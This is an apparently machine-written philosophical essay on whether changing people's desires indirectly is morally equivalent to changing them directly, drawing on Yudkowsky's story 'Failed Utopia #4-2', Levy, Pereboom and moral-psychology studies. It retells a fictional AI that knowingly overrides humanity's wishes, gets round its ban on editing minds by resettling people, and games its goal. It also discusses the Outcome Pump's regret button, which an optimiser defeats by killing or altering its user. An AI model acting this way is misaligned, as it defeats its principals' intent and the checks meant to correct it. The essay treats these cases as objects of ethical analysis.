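# Is changing people's desires indirectly morally the same as changing them directly?

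## The story that raises the question, and the terms needed to answer it

People change what others want in two broad ways, directly and indirectly. Direct change acts on the brain or mind itself, without passing through what the person perceives and does, as when a doctor prescribes a drug that dulls a craving or a surgeon implants an electrode. Indirect change acts on something else, such as a job, a town or a marriage, to which the person then responds. The question is whether this difference matters morally when the outcome is the same. For example, a man might stop loving his wife because someone put a chemical in his coffee, or because someone arranged for him to live far from her and next door to somebody else.

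Parents, advertisers and doctors all face small versions of the problem. Writers on artificial intelligence took it up because a very capable machine, told to make people happy, could change everyone's desires at once, directly or indirectly, and could predict the result far better than any parent or advertiser.

A preference is a ranking of outcomes that guides a person's choices; "desire" and "want" are everyday words for it. A value is a preference the person stands by on reflection and uses to judge other preferences. A smoker who craves a cigarette but disapproves of the craving has a preference for smoking and, most likely, a value of staying healthy by which she judges that preference. Her wish to be rid of the craving is a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have or how they may change. An intermediary is the person, relationship or circumstance through which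 an indirect change passes. If the smoker takes up running because a new colleague runs, and loses the taste for smoking, the colleague is the intermediary.

### The story

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of artificial intelligence, included both direct and indirect ways of changing people's desires in a very short story called "Failed Utopia #4-2". He published it in January 2009 on the blog Overcoming Bias, in a series of posts about what a good future would contain.

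Stephen Grass wakes in a stone cell. He is younger, a fingertip he lost years ago has grown back, and his wedding ring is gone. A woman is weeping in the corner, and she is more beautiful than anyone he has ever met, including his wife. Then a withered figure appears and tells its own history as a fairy tale. A fool who was almost wise found an infant genie, which is an AI, and raised it. He gave it a single wish, that people be happy, because he thought this included every other wish. While the genie was young, it asked about other ways of making people happy, such as drugs, pleasant lies and lives arranged from outside. So the fool made it never want to lie, never want to arrange people's lives and, above all, never want to tamper with anyone's mind or personality. He took one hundred and seven precautions in all and thought he was being very careful.

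The AI then grew up in about three hours and worked out what would make people happiest. It tells Stephen that men and women can make each other somewhat happy, but that their desires and natures differ too much to reconcile "without touching your minds". It has therefore moved all the men to Mars and all the women to a place very far away, and has created ideal partners for both. The men's partners are called verthandi. The one in the cell insists that she is a conscious person of flesh and blood who is five minutes old. Stephen's wife Helen and his daughter are well and will have long, happy lives, but he will not see them for a long time, "and by then matters between you will have changed". Mars has no industry, so the men must reinvent technology before anyone can travel, and the AI predicts that Helen will not stay faithful for the decades this will take. It expects humans to be considerably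 happier starting in about a week.

Stephen protests. The AI replies that it can predict every argument he will make and knows people would never have wanted it programmed this way, but it "was not programmed to care". His objection is not on the list of prohibitions. But one precaution shuts the AI down if ninety per cent of humanity asks for its death. The count stands at 89.8 per cent as it speaks, and a moment later it vanishes, leaving everything it has done in place. Stephen walks out of the cell, sees the Earth as a blue spark in the sky, and vomits on the new grass.

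The AI did consider the direct route. It could have edited Stephen and Helen until each was the other's ideal partner, which would have preserved the marriage and left their daughter with both parents. The precaution against tampering with minds rules this out, so the AI instead plans to separate every husband from his wife without editing anyone. Someone who thinks direct change is always worse has to hold that the AI wronged the Grasses less this way than it would have by editing them into a happier marriage, which is not obvious. The story is also a poor test of the two routes, because the edit and the separation lead to different outcomes. A fair comparison needs a matched pair of cases in which Stephen stops loving Helen, one because the AI has rewired him and the other because it has moved him to Mars and given him somebody else.

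The programmer partly anticipated the indirect route, since he made the AI averse to arranging people's lives. Yudkowsky doesn't explain how an AI with that aversion can deport all of humanity. Presumably the programmer was thinking of a life scripted event by event, whereas the AI only sets the starting conditions. Anyone who tries to write a ban on indirect change will face the same problem, because almost everything one person does for another arranges that person's life a little.

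### An optimiser that understands and does not care

The AI in the story is an optimiser, a system that searches for the actions that score highest on a fixed goal. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an essay about an imaginary machine called the Outcome Pump, shows how such a system goes wrong. The user defines a function that scores possible futures, and the Pump makes the highest-scoring one likely. As a safeguard, the Pump has a Regret Button, and any future in which the user presses it gets a huge negative score. In the essay's example, the user has barely begun to reach for the button when a burning beam falls and crushes him. Nobody presses the button, so this future scores very well. The designer meant the button to measure regret, but the function penalises only the pressing of the button, not the regret itself.

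An optimiser could keep the button unpressed by killing the user or by changing him so that he no longer wants to press it. In the comments under "Failed Utopia #4-2", Will Pearson offered a wish that he hoped would be safe from bad outcomes: that the future turn out so that he would not regret making the wish. Someone replied that the genie had just removed his capacity for regret. Pearson meant regret as judged by the man he was when he made the wish, which rules out that trick but raises the question of whose preferences should be used to judge the outcome. An optimiser whose score depends on how people feel about the world can raise that score by changing the world to suit them or by changing what they want. A ban on directly altering minds blocks only one way of changing what they want.

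Yudkowsky's AI understands what people want. *How likely the AI that knows it's evil?*, a short essay written in response to the story, finds this hard to believe. It argues that an AI that could grasp one hundred and seven precautions could surely have grasped an instruction to reprogram itself as people would wish if they had known the consequences. The programmer must therefore have done almost all the difficult work and then made one very stupid mistake. The essay sees a bigger risk in a machine that is superhuman at breaking into computers and planning wars but worse than people at understanding what people want. That forecast may well be right, but Yudkowsky's less likely AI is more useful for the moral question because it does not act out of ignorance. It knows that Stephen objects, and it even grants that he is not mistaken "in any real sense".

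The shutdown rule involves a similar indifference. In a later discussion of the story on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked why an AI that could predict every argument had not also predicted reaching the ninety per cent threshold and avoided it. Another supposed that the precaution was simply a rule, "If X happens, shut down", with no penalty for X in the AI's goal. On that reading, the AI had no reason to avoid the threshold or to treat several billion requests for its death as evidence that it had done something wrong.

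A "failed utopia" is a world that an optimiser built to be good for people but that lacks something essential they value. Yudkowsky intended the world in this story to be one, though many of his readers thought it sounded fine.

### Did the AI change what anybody wants?

The story ends on the first night, before any attachment has faded, so the commenters could only argue about the forecast. Most of them accepted it as true and disagreed over how to describe it.

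AdeleneDawner argued that the utopia fails because the AI modifies human desires wholesale, and that doing so by proxy "doesn't change that it's doing that". Another commenter allowed that an artificial partner might conceivably bring happiness, but would count this as "direct adjustment of my mind", or as something so close to it as to make no difference. Both reject the AI's excuse, but for different reasons. AdeleneDawner accepts that the AI worked through an intermediary and denies that this excuses it. The other commenter doubts that the method was indirect at all, so this objection is first about how to classify the method and only then about ethics.

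One commenter disagreed with both and called the story's world "mildly unfriendly". The commenter contrasted the story with one in which an AI forcibly rewrites people's values. In this story, the commenter argued, the AI changes no values but creates a situation in which the values involved in searching for a loved one override Stephen's fidelity to the loved one he already has, even though he himself would rank fidelity higher.

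Part of this disagreement disappears once we distinguish preferences from values. If the AI's forecast is right, Stephen's preferences change. On the first night he would rather get back to Helen than stay, and twenty years later he would not. His values may or may not have changed too. If the AI has only built a situation in which he acts on the wrong value, the older Stephen is like a dieter in a house full of cake. He lives with his verthandi, but on reflection he still thinks he should have held out for his wife. If the AI has changed his values, he sees the vow as something that used to matter to him. The AI forecasts that matters will have changed and that Helen will not stay faithful, which is consistent with either possibility.

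Z. M. Davis expected the deeper change. An earlier commenter had asked what was so bad about the arrangement, given that men and women could choose to reunite in a few decades. Davis answered that the most horrifying part was that they would not choose to. By the time they had rebuilt spacecraft, they would be too happy to want their old lives back, and nobody can sulk for twenty years, even if everything they now care about depends on it. Davis thought that an environment a superintelligence had optimised to change people's values could probably shift even the deepest ones, because the range of possible environments is so large.

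This is a serious argument, but it claims more than the plot supports. The AI optimised Mars for happiness, which doesn't settle whether it also meant old loves to fade. Other commenters doubted the forecast. One expected to be in their fifties or sixties after a few decades, with a father who might well still be alive, and saw no reason why a superb partner should make anyone stop missing their father. That seems right about fathers, and it narrows Davis's claim. The verthandi threatens Stephen's love for Helen because she offers the same kind of relationship, but she can't replace his daughter. An environment that also ended his attachment to his daughter would have to work in some other way, perhaps through long absence.

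Some commenters looked for the same effect on a smaller scale. DanielLC bet that a skilled human could break up a couple in a week without separating them first, and thought that if a human could do it, so could a verthandi. One reader compared the story with their own "morning dose" of a cruder helpful genie. A person who takes many small steps from A to B may arrive somewhere they would have refused to jump to at the start, because their desires changed along the way. The reader compared this to a path through a non-conservative vector field, where the total gained or lost between two points depends on the path taken. If desires behave like that, whether B is better than A may depend on the route between them.

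Jiro varied the case. In one version, the AI makes no artificial partners. It calculates that everyone would be happier with a different human being, re-pairs the whole species, and puts former couples on separate planets. This removes the made-to-order person but keeps the forced separation. In another version, the AI calculates that pleasure would outweigh the loss of relationships, so it breaks them all up and "wireheads" everyone by stimulating the brain's pleasure system directly. Jiro suggested that life with an artificial partner resembles wireheading, in that people might refuse it beforehand and still be happier once in it. Nornagest objected that this stretches the idea of wireheading too far. Bias, ignorance or immaturity often leads people to reject things they later come to endorse. A child who finds girls disgusting, for example, will probably change that opinion. Relatively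 few of these cases involve an overpowering stimulus or do serious damage to a person's goals.

Nornagest has the stronger argument in that exchange. A person can refuse wireheading, verthandi, or learning to like olives beforehand and be content afterward, so that pattern alone cannot show that any two of them are morally alike. We still need to explain how the routes to contentment differ.

### Four ways to draw the line

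Suppose someone wants Stephen to stop longing for Helen, and any of five methods would work. They could slip him a drug that dulls attachment, or hypnotise him and suggest that he no longer cares. They could surround him with advertising in which men on Mars are happy with new partners, or cut him off from his friends so that nobody who knew Helen ever mentions her. Or they could give him the verthandi, as the AI does. Which of these methods count as direct and which as indirect depends on the test we use.

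The medium test classifies an influence by the physical form in which it arrives. Chemicals in the blood, electric current and surgery are direct, while light and sound that reach a person through the senses are indirect. By this test, the drug is the only direct method of the five. A stranger could apply the test without knowing anything about Stephen's thoughts, which is its main appeal. But every change of desire is ultimately a change in the brain, so the test depends entirely on how the influence enters, and that is not always clear. Yudkowsky's AI reports that it has increased Stephen's bodily capacity for pleasure "without touching your mind", and it has reversed his ageing, which presumably gives him a younger man's hormones. The AI counts these as changes to his body, but they may also affect his mind.

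A second approach is to count causal steps: the fewer the steps between what someone does and the change in Stephen, the more direct the change. The drug and the hypnotist's suggestion involve few steps. Isolation involves more, since his friends' absence affects him over months. So does the partner, whom he must meet, live with and come to love before Helen matters less to him. This test ranks methods by directness but doesn't draw a line between direct and indirect. The count also depends on how finely one describes the process. Swallowing a pill is one event, or a dozen if one separately counts what happens in the stomach, in the bloodstream and at the receptors. People care about the length of the chain because a long one is usually harder to control and gives the target more chances to turn aside. But that is because human planners have limited foresight, and an AI that can predict what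 Helen will do over the coming decades can control the outcome even through a long chain.

On the reasoning test, a change is indirect when it works through the person's own perception and reasoning, and direct when it bypasses them. This comes closest to what most people seem to mean. The legal theorist Christoph Bublitz bases a moral argument on a similar distinction, which he ties to mental integrity, a proposed right against interference with one's mind, modelled on the right to bodily integrity. The drug is again direct. Hypnosis shows that perception and reasoning are separate tests, because Stephen hears the suggestion but does not weigh it as he would a friend's advice (how much of their own judgement subjects keep under hypnosis is disputed). Advertising can fall on either side, since a poster that states a price gives a man something to reason about, but the two-hundredth picture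 of a smiling couple does not. In isolation, Stephen may reason perfectly well while somebody else controls what he has to reason about.

The verthandi is harder to place on this test than she first appears. Stephen's mind labels her the most beautiful woman he has ever met before he has had time to think, and a page later he notices that he distrusts his own impulse to be gallant. That first attraction, like the drug's effect, doesn't involve reasoning. Yet over the following years he would have real reasons to love her. She is a person who shares his predicament and may be kind to him. He would also have reason to give up on Helen, since he cannot get to her. If his longing for Helen fades because he has adjusted to that fact, the result is an adaptive preference, one that a person forms by adjusting to the options they happen to have. Such adjustment can be sensible, but here the AI chose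 which options he would have.

Under the agency test, a change is indirect if another agent's choice comes between whoever wants the change and the change itself. The law has a similar idea: a free and deliberate act by a third party can break the chain of causation between a wrongdoer and a harm. A drug is direct if the schemer administers it in person, but indirect if a nurse decides to hand it over. An advertisement that a machine composes and displays also counts as direct, though intuitively it seems indirect. Isolation is direct if someone locks the friends out, and indirect if someone talks them into staying away. If the verthandi is the person she claims to be, her affection is her own, and so her choice intervenes. But the AI designed her as Stephen's complement, and if that settled in advance what she would choose, it is less clear that her choice breaks the causal chain.

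| Method | Medium | Causal steps | Reasoning | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug, given by the schemer | Direct | Direct | Direct | Direct |
| Hypnosis, by the schemer | Indirect | Direct | Indirect if perception is enough, direct if reasoning must do the work | Direct |
| Advertising, made by a machine | Indirect | In between | Varies with the advertisement | Direct |
| Isolation from friends | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect, on evidence someone else controls | Indirect only if the friends agree to stay away |
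| The story's partner | Indirect | Indirect | Mostly indirect, though attraction comes first | Indirect if she could have chosen otherwise |

The drug counts as direct in every column and the partner as indirect, though less clearly in the last two. The contrast is vivid, but because all four properties change together, it cannot show which of them matters. A reader who feels that the drug is worse might be reacting to the chemical, the speed, the bypassed judgement or the absence of anyone else who could have said no. The cases in the middle are more useful. Hypnosis involves no chemical, so someone who finds hypnotising Stephen out of his marriage just as bad as drugging him out of it has learned that their objection is not to the medium. Someone who minds the locked-out friends as much as the hypnosis can probably rule out the number of steps as well.

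In the everyday definition, a direct change is one that does not pass through what a person perceives and does. This definition follows the perception half of the reasoning test, so hypnosis and most advertising count as indirect. It is convenient for sorting cases but does not determine whether they are ethical.

### What "morally the same" could mean

The equivalence claim is that indirect and direct change are morally the same when the aim, consent, predictability and result are the same. The matched pair, in which an AI either rewires Stephen's brain or resettles him on Mars, nearly meets these conditions. He consents to neither, he loses his love for Helen in both, and the AI can predict one outcome about as well as the other. But the aims may differ, since an AI that cuts the love out of his brain plainly intends to remove it, while an AI that moves him to Mars may only expect him to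 lose it.

"Morally the same" can mean that two acts are wrong for the same reason. Poisoning a man and pushing him off a cliff are both wrong because they kill him. Rewiring Stephen and resettling him could, for instance, both be wrong because somebody else has decided whom he will love. Or the rewiring might be wrong because it invades his brain, and the resettlement because it uses a newborn woman as a tool. Calling both "manipulation" tends to obscure whether they are wrong for the same reason. Manipulation is influence that is wrong because of how it works on a person, but accounts differ on which feature makes it wrong, so two people can agree that both routes are manipulative and still disagree about why.

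"Morally the same" can also mean that the two ways of changing desires are equally wrong. Acts that are wrong for the same reason may not be equally wrong, as with stealing five pounds and stealing a pensioner's savings. A betrayal and a beating, meanwhile, might be about as bad as each other for reasons that have little in common. A defender of the equivalence claim could therefore concede that the reasons differ and still argue that the degree of wrongness is the same.

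Lastly, it can mean that either route equally disqualifies a world from being a utopia. AdeleneDawner's comment uses this sense, since it explains why the utopia failed and does not compare the AI's conduct with anything else. The rewired world could be much worse than the resettled one, and neither would be a utopia.

It is also a judgement about worlds, while the other two are about acts. Suppose no AI had existed and an accident had stranded the men on Mars among strangers whom they came to love. Nobody would have wronged Stephen, but he would still have lost Helen and, later, the wish to have her back. Anyone who thinks this world falls short of utopia thinks so because of what its people have lost, and how their desires changed doesn't matter to that judgement. Someone who would accept this world but reject the AI's version, with the same people and feelings in both, must think that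 how people came by their desires partly determines how good their world is.

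## The view that the route makes no moral difference

In the matched pair drawn from the story, the AI may not have the same aim in both cases. A defender of the equivalence claim needs a pair in which the aim is the same.

Edwin and Ian have each been happily married for fifteen years. A capable AI wants each of them to stop loving his wife and to love a particular neighbour instead. It asks neither man and knows that both would refuse. It rewires Edwin's brain while he sleeps, and he wakes up in love with the neighbour. It ships Ian to a remote settlement with no way of writing home, and gives him a neighbour designed to suit him. He misses his wife badly at first, but after six years he no longer does, and he has fallen in love with the neighbour. The AI was 99 per cent sure of the outcome in both cases. Each man ends up living contentedly with his new partner, remembers his marriage accurately,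 and would not go back to it.

In this controlled pair, aim, knowledge, consent, predictability and end state are all the same. The obvious remaining difference is time, since Ian spends years missing his wife while Edwin feels nothing. But that counts against the indirect route, and it is easy to remove. If Ian's neighbour can win him over in a week, as DanielLC bet that a verthandi could, Ian suffers for only about a week.

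Ian can also say why he loves his neighbour. She sat up with him when he had a fever, and she is funny about the mayor. Edwin can find things to like about his neighbour too, but he loved her before he found them. This difference looks more serious. The defender replies that the AI chose Ian's neighbour because she would supply him with such reasons. Similarly, a barrister who showed a jury only the true facts that help his client would tell them nothing false, but would still strongly influence the verdict. Someone might answer that Ian's love depends on what his neighbour is like, so he would leave if she turned cruel. But if the two men end in the same state, Edwin would leave too. For the comparison to be fair, Edwin's love must respond to his neighbour from then on exactly as Ian's does.

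The remaining difference is in how the two men's loves began. Ian's began with things he noticed about a woman, while Edwin's began with a rearrangement of his neurons. A person may care about this, much as people care whether a friend first sought them out because he liked them or because somebody paid him to. The defender can reply that both histories begin with the same plan, and that the plan explains better than anything Ian noticed why he now loves this woman and not his wife. I doubt this will fully satisfy anyone who cares about the history.

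The case for equivalence therefore depends on ruling out every moral difference between the two routes. Two possible differences remain. The edit interferes with Edwin's mind itself, which some philosophers think he has a right to keep intact, and the resettlement uses a newly made woman as a tool. The controlled pair can't show that these are morally irrelevant. But anyone who thinks one of the men has suffered the greater wrong has to name a difference of this kind, because the AI's intentions, its foresight, the men's refusal and their eventual contentment are the same in both cases.

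### When the plan works sixty times in a hundred

Suppose the AI is worse at planning lives than at rewiring brains, so that only 60 of every 100 men it resettles as it did Ian stop loving their wives. Many people would judge this resettlement more leniently than the one that works 99 times in 100, and might conclude that it is better than the edit. The leniency makes sense in one respect, since 39 fewer men stop loving their wives. But an edit that fails 40 times in 100 because of poor equipment has the same advantage, so a fair comparison is between a resettlement and an edit that each work 60 per cent of the time.

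Even then the resettlement may seem milder. The forty Edwins who wake up unchanged were lucky, whereas some of the forty Ians who hold out thought about their wives and their promises and decided to wait. A plan that can fail in this way seems to leave the decision partly with its target. To test that thought, let the AI learn to tell in advance which sixty men will give in, and let it send only those. Its success rate rises to nearly 100 per cent, though no man thinks or chooses any differently from before. Anyone who now judges the AI more harshly is responding to what it knows, since each man's ability to resist has stayed the same. (Picking out the men who will give in may be a further wrong, but an AI that picks out the brains on which its electrodes will work does much the same thing.)

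Failure is also worse on the indirect route. When an edit fails, Edwin wakes up at home next to a wife he still loves, whereas a failed resettlement leaves Ian stuck in a remote settlement, still in love with a woman he can't reach. Forty failures in a hundred would leave forty men lonely in this way, so the less reliable resettlement could easily do more harm than the less reliable edit.

This is the best part of the case for equivalence. A rule of thumb that treats indirect schemes as milder works tolerably well when a man tries to end a friend's marriage by repeatedly inviting the friend to dinner with an attractive colleague, since the man will probably fail and knows it. The rule is much harder to justify when the schemer has the AI's foresight.

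### Levy's parity principle

The philosopher Neil Levy turned the idea that the route doesn't matter into a principle. In *Neuroethics* (2007), a book on the ethics of brain science, he drew on the extended mind thesis, which Andy Clark and David Chalmers put forward in 1998. Their main example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who records what he learns in a notebook and looks it up when he needs it. Clark and Chalmers argue that because the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, it is literally part of his mind, which therefore extends beyond his skull. Levy concluded in *Rethinking neuroethics in the light of the extended mind thesis* that interventions in the brain cannot be especially problematic just because they are internal.

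*Against Strong Ethical Parity* (Heinrichs, 2017) quotes a strong and a weak version of Levy's ethical parity principle. According to strong parity, because the mind extends into the environment, altering the external props a person thinks with is, other things being equal, ethically on a par with altering the brain. According to weak parity, which makes no claim about where the mind is, the two are ethically on a par exactly to the extent that our reasons for objecting to one also apply to the other.

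Strong parity has large consequences. *Extended Mind-Control* (2006), a blog post about Levy's ideas that predates the book, reports his proposal that closing libraries or cutting education budgets is equivalent to impairing people's minds. The post also offers a less metaphysical way to reach that conclusion, by denying that there is a moral difference between interfering with people and failing to provide them with what they need. That is a strong claim, since it implies that a government that neglects its schools may be doing something equivalent to lobotomising children.

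Heinrichs points out that strong parity also needs Levy's unstated premise that everything that contributes to the workings of a mind has the same moral value and so, for example, the same claim to protection. The premise is doubtful. Hair and kidneys are both parts of the body, but nobody thinks cutting off hair is as bad as cutting out a kidney. Heinrichs asks whether taking Otto's notebook is really as bad as destroying the part of his brain that remembers to use it, and whether covering the paper on which someone is doing sums is as bad as briefly using magnetic stimulation to disable her ability to calculate. These examples damage the premise less than they seem to, because the external losses are easier to undo. Otto can start another notebook, and the woman can move the hand that covers her paper. If a thief burned the only copy of a notebook that held everything Otto had learned in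 ten years, the comparison with brain damage would seem less strained.

In the case of Edwin and Ian, however, strong parity supports a complaint about Ian losing part of his memory but leaves open what to say about him losing his love. Ian's wife may well be one of the props he thinks with, if she is the one who remembers his friends' birthdays and where they spent the summer of the flood. Clark and Chalmers allow that in an unusually interdependent couple, one partner could serve the other as the notebook serves Otto. Taking Ian away from her would then resemble giving him a small brain lesion. But it would do so from the first day, when he still loves her, and would continue to do so even if he loved her until he died.

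Weak parity is more useful because we can use it to check which objections to editing Edwin also apply to Ian. Edwin didn't agree to the edit, nor did Ian agree to the resettlement. Both lost something they valued, and neither can get his old love back by wishing for it or still wishes for it. The objection that brain surgery might cause a haemorrhage applies only to Edwin. As Heinrichs notes, Levy accepts that a low-risk procedure is preferable to a high-risk one with the same effect, and denies only that being inside the body matters in itself.

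But someone who thinks direct change is worse can accept weak parity too. She can say that she objects to the edit because it bypasses Edwin's judgement, and that this reason does not apply to Ian. In an Oxford seminar, Levy defended a stronger principle on which the means are irrelevant and all that matters is how an intervention affects the agent. He was answering Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel, who argue that direct interventions bypass people's psychological capacities and so leave them with states that they control less. A report on the seminar under the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *parity principle* heading adds that Levy wanted to compare only modifications with the same function. If direct change really does leave people with less control over their desires, Levy can count that as an effect and object to it. But in the controlled pair, Edwin and Ian have equal control over their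 new loves, so on his principle any objection to one case applies equally to the other.

Few of Levy's critics accept the extended mind as a foundation for this view. *Neuroethics and the Ethical Parity Principle* (2014) rejects strong parity and substantially modifies weak parity. Heinrichs also rejects strong parity, but agrees with Levy that changes to people's mental states deserve equal concern whatever causes them. One can therefore hold the equivalence claim without accepting the extended mind.

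### Professor Plum's four histories

Derk Pereboom's four-case argument is an objection to compatibilism about free will, the view that people can be responsible for what they do even if earlier events made it inevitable. Compatibilists usually set conditions for responsibility, such as that the person acts in character, endorses the desire he acts on, and can respond to reasons. In all four cases, Pereboom's character Professor Plum meets conditions of this sort and decides to kill someone called White for his own advantage.

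In Case 1, neuroscientists can control Plum's brain with radio-like technology. Just before he starts to think about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, and he decides to murder White. In Case 2, neuroscientists intervene only at the beginning of Plum's life, when they program him to weigh reasons in a way that is often egoistic. In his circumstances, this inevitably leads to the same decision. In Case 3, Plum's family and community trained him to weigh reasons in that way when he was too young to do anything about it. In Case 4, Plum grew up normally, without being manipulated, in a world where the past and the laws of nature determine everything, including his egoism and his decision.

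Pereboom expects most people to agree that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. He then argues that Plum is not responsible in Case 2 either, because moving the neuroscientists' work from the day of the murder to Plum's infancy makes no difference to his responsibility. He says the same of Case 3, where strict training replaces the programming, and of Case 4, where impersonal causes replace the trainers, because Plum has no more control over those causes than he had over his trainers. Pereboom concludes that the best explanation of all four verdicts is that causes beyond Plum's control determine his decision. If that is enough to excuse him, it excuses everyone in a deterministic world.

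The step from Case 2 to Case 3 matters most here, since it replaces a direct change with an indirect one made through Plum's family and community. He learns from them by watching, listening and being praised or punished. If programming and upbringing can excuse him equally, the route seems to make no moral difference.

Alfred Mele's zygote argument involves a more distant manipulator, a goddess called Diana who lives in a deterministic universe and can predict everything in it. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years, so she assembles a zygote with exactly the constitution that will bring it about. The zygote grows into Ernie, a thoughtful man with excellent self-control, who at thirty weighs his options and does what Diana wanted. She never intervenes in his brain. According to the argument, Ernie is not responsible because of how Diana made him, and his origin does not differ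 in any relevant way from that of an ordinary zygote in a deterministic universe, so nobody in such a universe is responsible. Mele set out the argument without committing himself to its conclusion. The neighbour is the person in Ian's settlement most like Ernie. She has presumably weighed her options too, but the AI chose her constitution so that she would one day love Ian.

Compatibilists have two standard replies. Those who take the hard line accept that Plum and Ernie are relevantly like the rest of us, and conclude that they are responsible. This conclusion is easier to accept for Ernie than for a man whose brain someone adjusted a minute ago. Those who take the soft line look for a difference between the cases. Demetriou (2010), in *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument*, took the soft line on the argument's original version, in which the neuroscientists in Case 1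 produced Plum's states from moment to moment. A man under that sort of control may hardly count as an agent, which would make him a poor guide to the other cases. Pereboom later replaced this control with the button press. Matheson (2015), in *In defence of the Four-Case Argument*, holds that Pereboom considerably weakened his argument in response to Demetriou, and didn't need to.

Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, puts more weight on directness. He argues that when someone manipulates an agent directly, the manipulator's activity becomes part of the causal process that produces the behaviour, and that this process no longer counts as the agent exercising intentional agency. If so, Plum's killing in Case 1 is not only unfree but also, in an important sense, not something he does intentionally. The argument applies less well to Edwin,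 because loving someone is not an action and the AI has stopped influencing him by the time he leaves his wife. He is more like the Plum of Case 2, whose programmers stopped intervening long before the killing.

A different objection concerns how many people the manipulation affects. Pereboom and Mele each begin with a single manipulated man and end with determinism, which applies to everyone. *The Four-Case Argument and the Existential/Universal Effect* presents evidence that this shift in scope affects people's judgements of freedom and responsibility, which challenges arguments that rely on those judgements staying the same. This evidence should also make us a little wary of our reactions to Edwin and Ian, since the story's AI influenced all the husbands.

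### From Plum's blame to the manipulator's wrong

Pereboom's argument is about whether Plum deserves blame for killing White, while the equivalence claim is about how badly somebody wronged Edwin and Ian. Pereboom's own cases show that these are separate questions. If he is right, Plum is equally blameless in all four. But nobody manipulated Plum in Case 4, so nobody wronged him in that way. In Case 3, how badly his family wronged him depends on what they intended. Parents who trained him to be selfish so that he would one day kill White wronged him gravely, but parents who merely admired toughness may just have brought him up badly. Since the wrong done to Plum can disappear while his responsibility stays the same, his responsibility can't be a measure of that wrong.

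The same point holds on the hard line. Someone who thinks Plum is fully responsible in Case 1 will still think the neuroscientists acted appallingly, because they turned him into a murderer and used him to kill White.

Pereboom's argument does bear on Edwin and Ian, but more narrowly. One reason for thinking the edit worse is that Edwin's new love isn't his own in the way that Ian's is. If Pereboom is right to treat Cases 2 and 3 alike, Plum is no more the author of his decision after early training than after early programming. That seems to weaken the appeal to authorship but doesn't defeat it, because Plum was a small child in both cases and had no settled values to override. Edwin and Ian were grown men who had chosen their wives and, on reflection, stood by the choice. Ian could draw on those values during his six years in the settlement, and Edwin never got the chance. A defender of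 the equivalence claim has to say that this chance, which the AI knew to be almost worthless, was worth almost nothing to Ian. That is plausible, but Pereboom's argument does not establish it.

His method transfers better than his conclusion. Suppose the AI rewires Edwin's brain overnight. Now suppose it makes the same changes in tiny steps over six years. Next, suppose it produces each step with sights and sounds chosen for their effect on his neurons, instead of with electrodes. Finally, suppose the sights and sounds come from a neighbour who doesn't know what purpose she is serving. Edwin's case is now the same as Ian's. Anyone who thinks Ian suffers the lesser wrong should be able to say where in the series the wrong became smaller. The natural place is the switch from electrodes to sights and sounds, but if the AI chose these for their effect on neurons and not for anything they tell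 Edwin, it is hard to see why the switch should make a large difference. Like other arguments by small steps, this one is vulnerable to the objection that small differences add up. Someone could hold that each step makes the wrong slightly smaller, and the series would not refute this, but he would still need to explain what decreases at each step.

### Why people judge indirect harm more mildly

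Many people will still feel that what happened to Ian is milder. Whether that feeling is evidence depends partly on where it comes from. Psychologists have studied the closely related tendency to judge indirect harm more leniently than direct harm.

Edward Royzman and Jonathan Baron (2002) asked people to compare two ways of causing the same harm. In one scenario, an official wants to break the rules and stop a former alcoholic from getting the next available liver. He can lower the man's priority score by 20 points or raise everyone else's by 20. In another, a zookeeper fighting a parasite can poison the animals it breeds in, wiping out five species, or poison the parasite with something that will also wipe out five species. Across eight scenarios, 54 people tended to call the direct option worse, with an average answer 0.70 standard deviations from "equal". Ziano, Wang and colleagues (2021),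 in *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, repeated the liver and zoo scenarios with 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 online workers in the United States. They found effects in the same direction but mostly weaker, from 0.24 to 0.55 standard deviations.

Royzman and Baron define indirect harm as harm that comes about as a by-product. This fits the zoo but not Ian, whose loss of love is the AI's aim. The liver scenario is closer to the controlled pair than the definition suggests, because the official wants the man to miss his turn whether he lowers the man's score or raises everyone else's. Judging from the average and spread of the American answers, roughly 55 per cent thought the two options equally wrong, 30 per cent thought the direct method, lowering the man's score, was worse, and 15 per cent thought the indirect method was worse.

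In *Dirty Work, Clean Hands*, Paharia, Kassam and colleagues (2009) studied how people judge harm done through an intermediary. They based their main scenario on Merck's sale of two cancer drugs. In their first experiment, 150 people rated how unethical a company had been on a scale from 1 to 10. Those who read that the company had raised the price of a cancer drug from $3 to $9 a pill gave it an average of 6.85. Those who read that it had sold the drug to a smaller firm, which then charged $15, gave it 5.05, although this left patients worse off. A third group saw both versions side by side and, on average, judged the sale more unethical. Paharia and colleagues found the same reversal with a developer who sells polluted land and an electricity company that sells a dirty power station.

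People might judge the seller less harshly because it may not have known what the buyer would do, or may not have been able to control it. To test this, the researchers fixed the final price at $9 in every version and stated what the seller knew and controlled. In one experiment each person read a single version, and in another each person rated all four.

| What company X did | Average rating when people read one version (518 people) | Average rating when people read all four (43 people) |
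|---|---|---|
| Raised the price itself | 7.45 | 5.92 |
| Sold the drug to Y, which raised the price | 5.85 | 4.56 |
| Sold the drug, knowing that Y would raise the price | 6.35 | 5.77 |
| Paid Y under contract to sell the drug at the higher price | 6.62 | 5.76 |

People who read only one version were more lenient towards indirect harm even when company X had full knowledge and control, while people who could compare all four were more lenient only when X's knowledge and control were unclear. Paharia and colleagues conclude that the leniency is a bias. They argue that the reversals in the first experiments are inconsistent, and that the two most plausible justifications for leniency don't explain people's judgments when they see one version at a time.

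That conclusion is probably right for drug prices, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Only 43 people rated all four versions. Judging by the other comparisons in that experiment, the margin of error on the gap between raising the price and hiring Y to do it was around 0.8 points either way, so the experiment could have missed a gap as large as the 0.83 points found in the bigger one. Seeing four near-identical stories in a row may also push people to give consistent answers, whatever they think. The researchers acknowledge that side-by-side comparison can lead people to neglect things they grasp better by intuition.

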